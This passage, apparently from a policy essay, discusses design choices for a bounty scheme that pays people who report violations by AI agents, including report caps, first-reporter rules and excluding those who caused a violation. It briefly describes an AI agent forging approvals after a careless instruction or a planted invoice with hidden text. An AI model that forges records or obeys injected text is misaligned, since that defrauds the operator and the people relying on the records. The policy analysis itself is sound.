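Capping reports per person would stop the most prolific senders. If the SEC had accepted at most 50 tips from each person in fiscal 2025, its two heaviest users could have sent 100 between them instead of 12,000. But an automated reporter can open new accounts, so the cap would require identity checks, which would deter people who need anonymity. The cap would also block a challenger whose software had found 500 genuine violations, unless it rose with each proven report.

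Capping the award would discourage liars and people with weak evidence, but a cap of $100,000 would also discourage reporters with as much at risk as the engineer.

### First reporters and reporters who caused the violation

Paying only the first reporter makes waiting to report risky. It also prevents the scheme from paying repeatedly for one finding, which matters when many challengers run the same software on the same records. The adjudicator must still handle the duplicates, but software could group most of them.

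A rule that pays only the first reporter encourages people to report before they have good evidence. It also gives nothing to a second witness whose documents might prove the case. The SEC can divide an award among several people according to how much each one's information mattered and when it arrived. A scheme could combine the two approaches by letting the first reporter reserve a place with a short notice, requiring the full evidence within 30 days, and setting aside part of the bounty for later witnesses.

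Denying bounties to anyone who caused the violation removes the profit from provoking one, but a broad exclusion would shut out some of the best witnesses. A product manager might have written a careless instruction that led the agent to forge approvals, or a supplier might have sent a confusing invoice in good faith. The adjudicator could rerun the agent without the invoice to test whether it contributed to the forgery, but that wouldn't show whether the supplier intended it to. The exclusion should require evidence of intent, such as hidden text or thousands of nearly identical invoices.

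Someone who provokes a violation could also ask a friend to report it. To catch this, the adjudicator would have to learn who the reporter was before paying, even if the operator never found out. Some employees would not trust anyone with their name, so they would not report.
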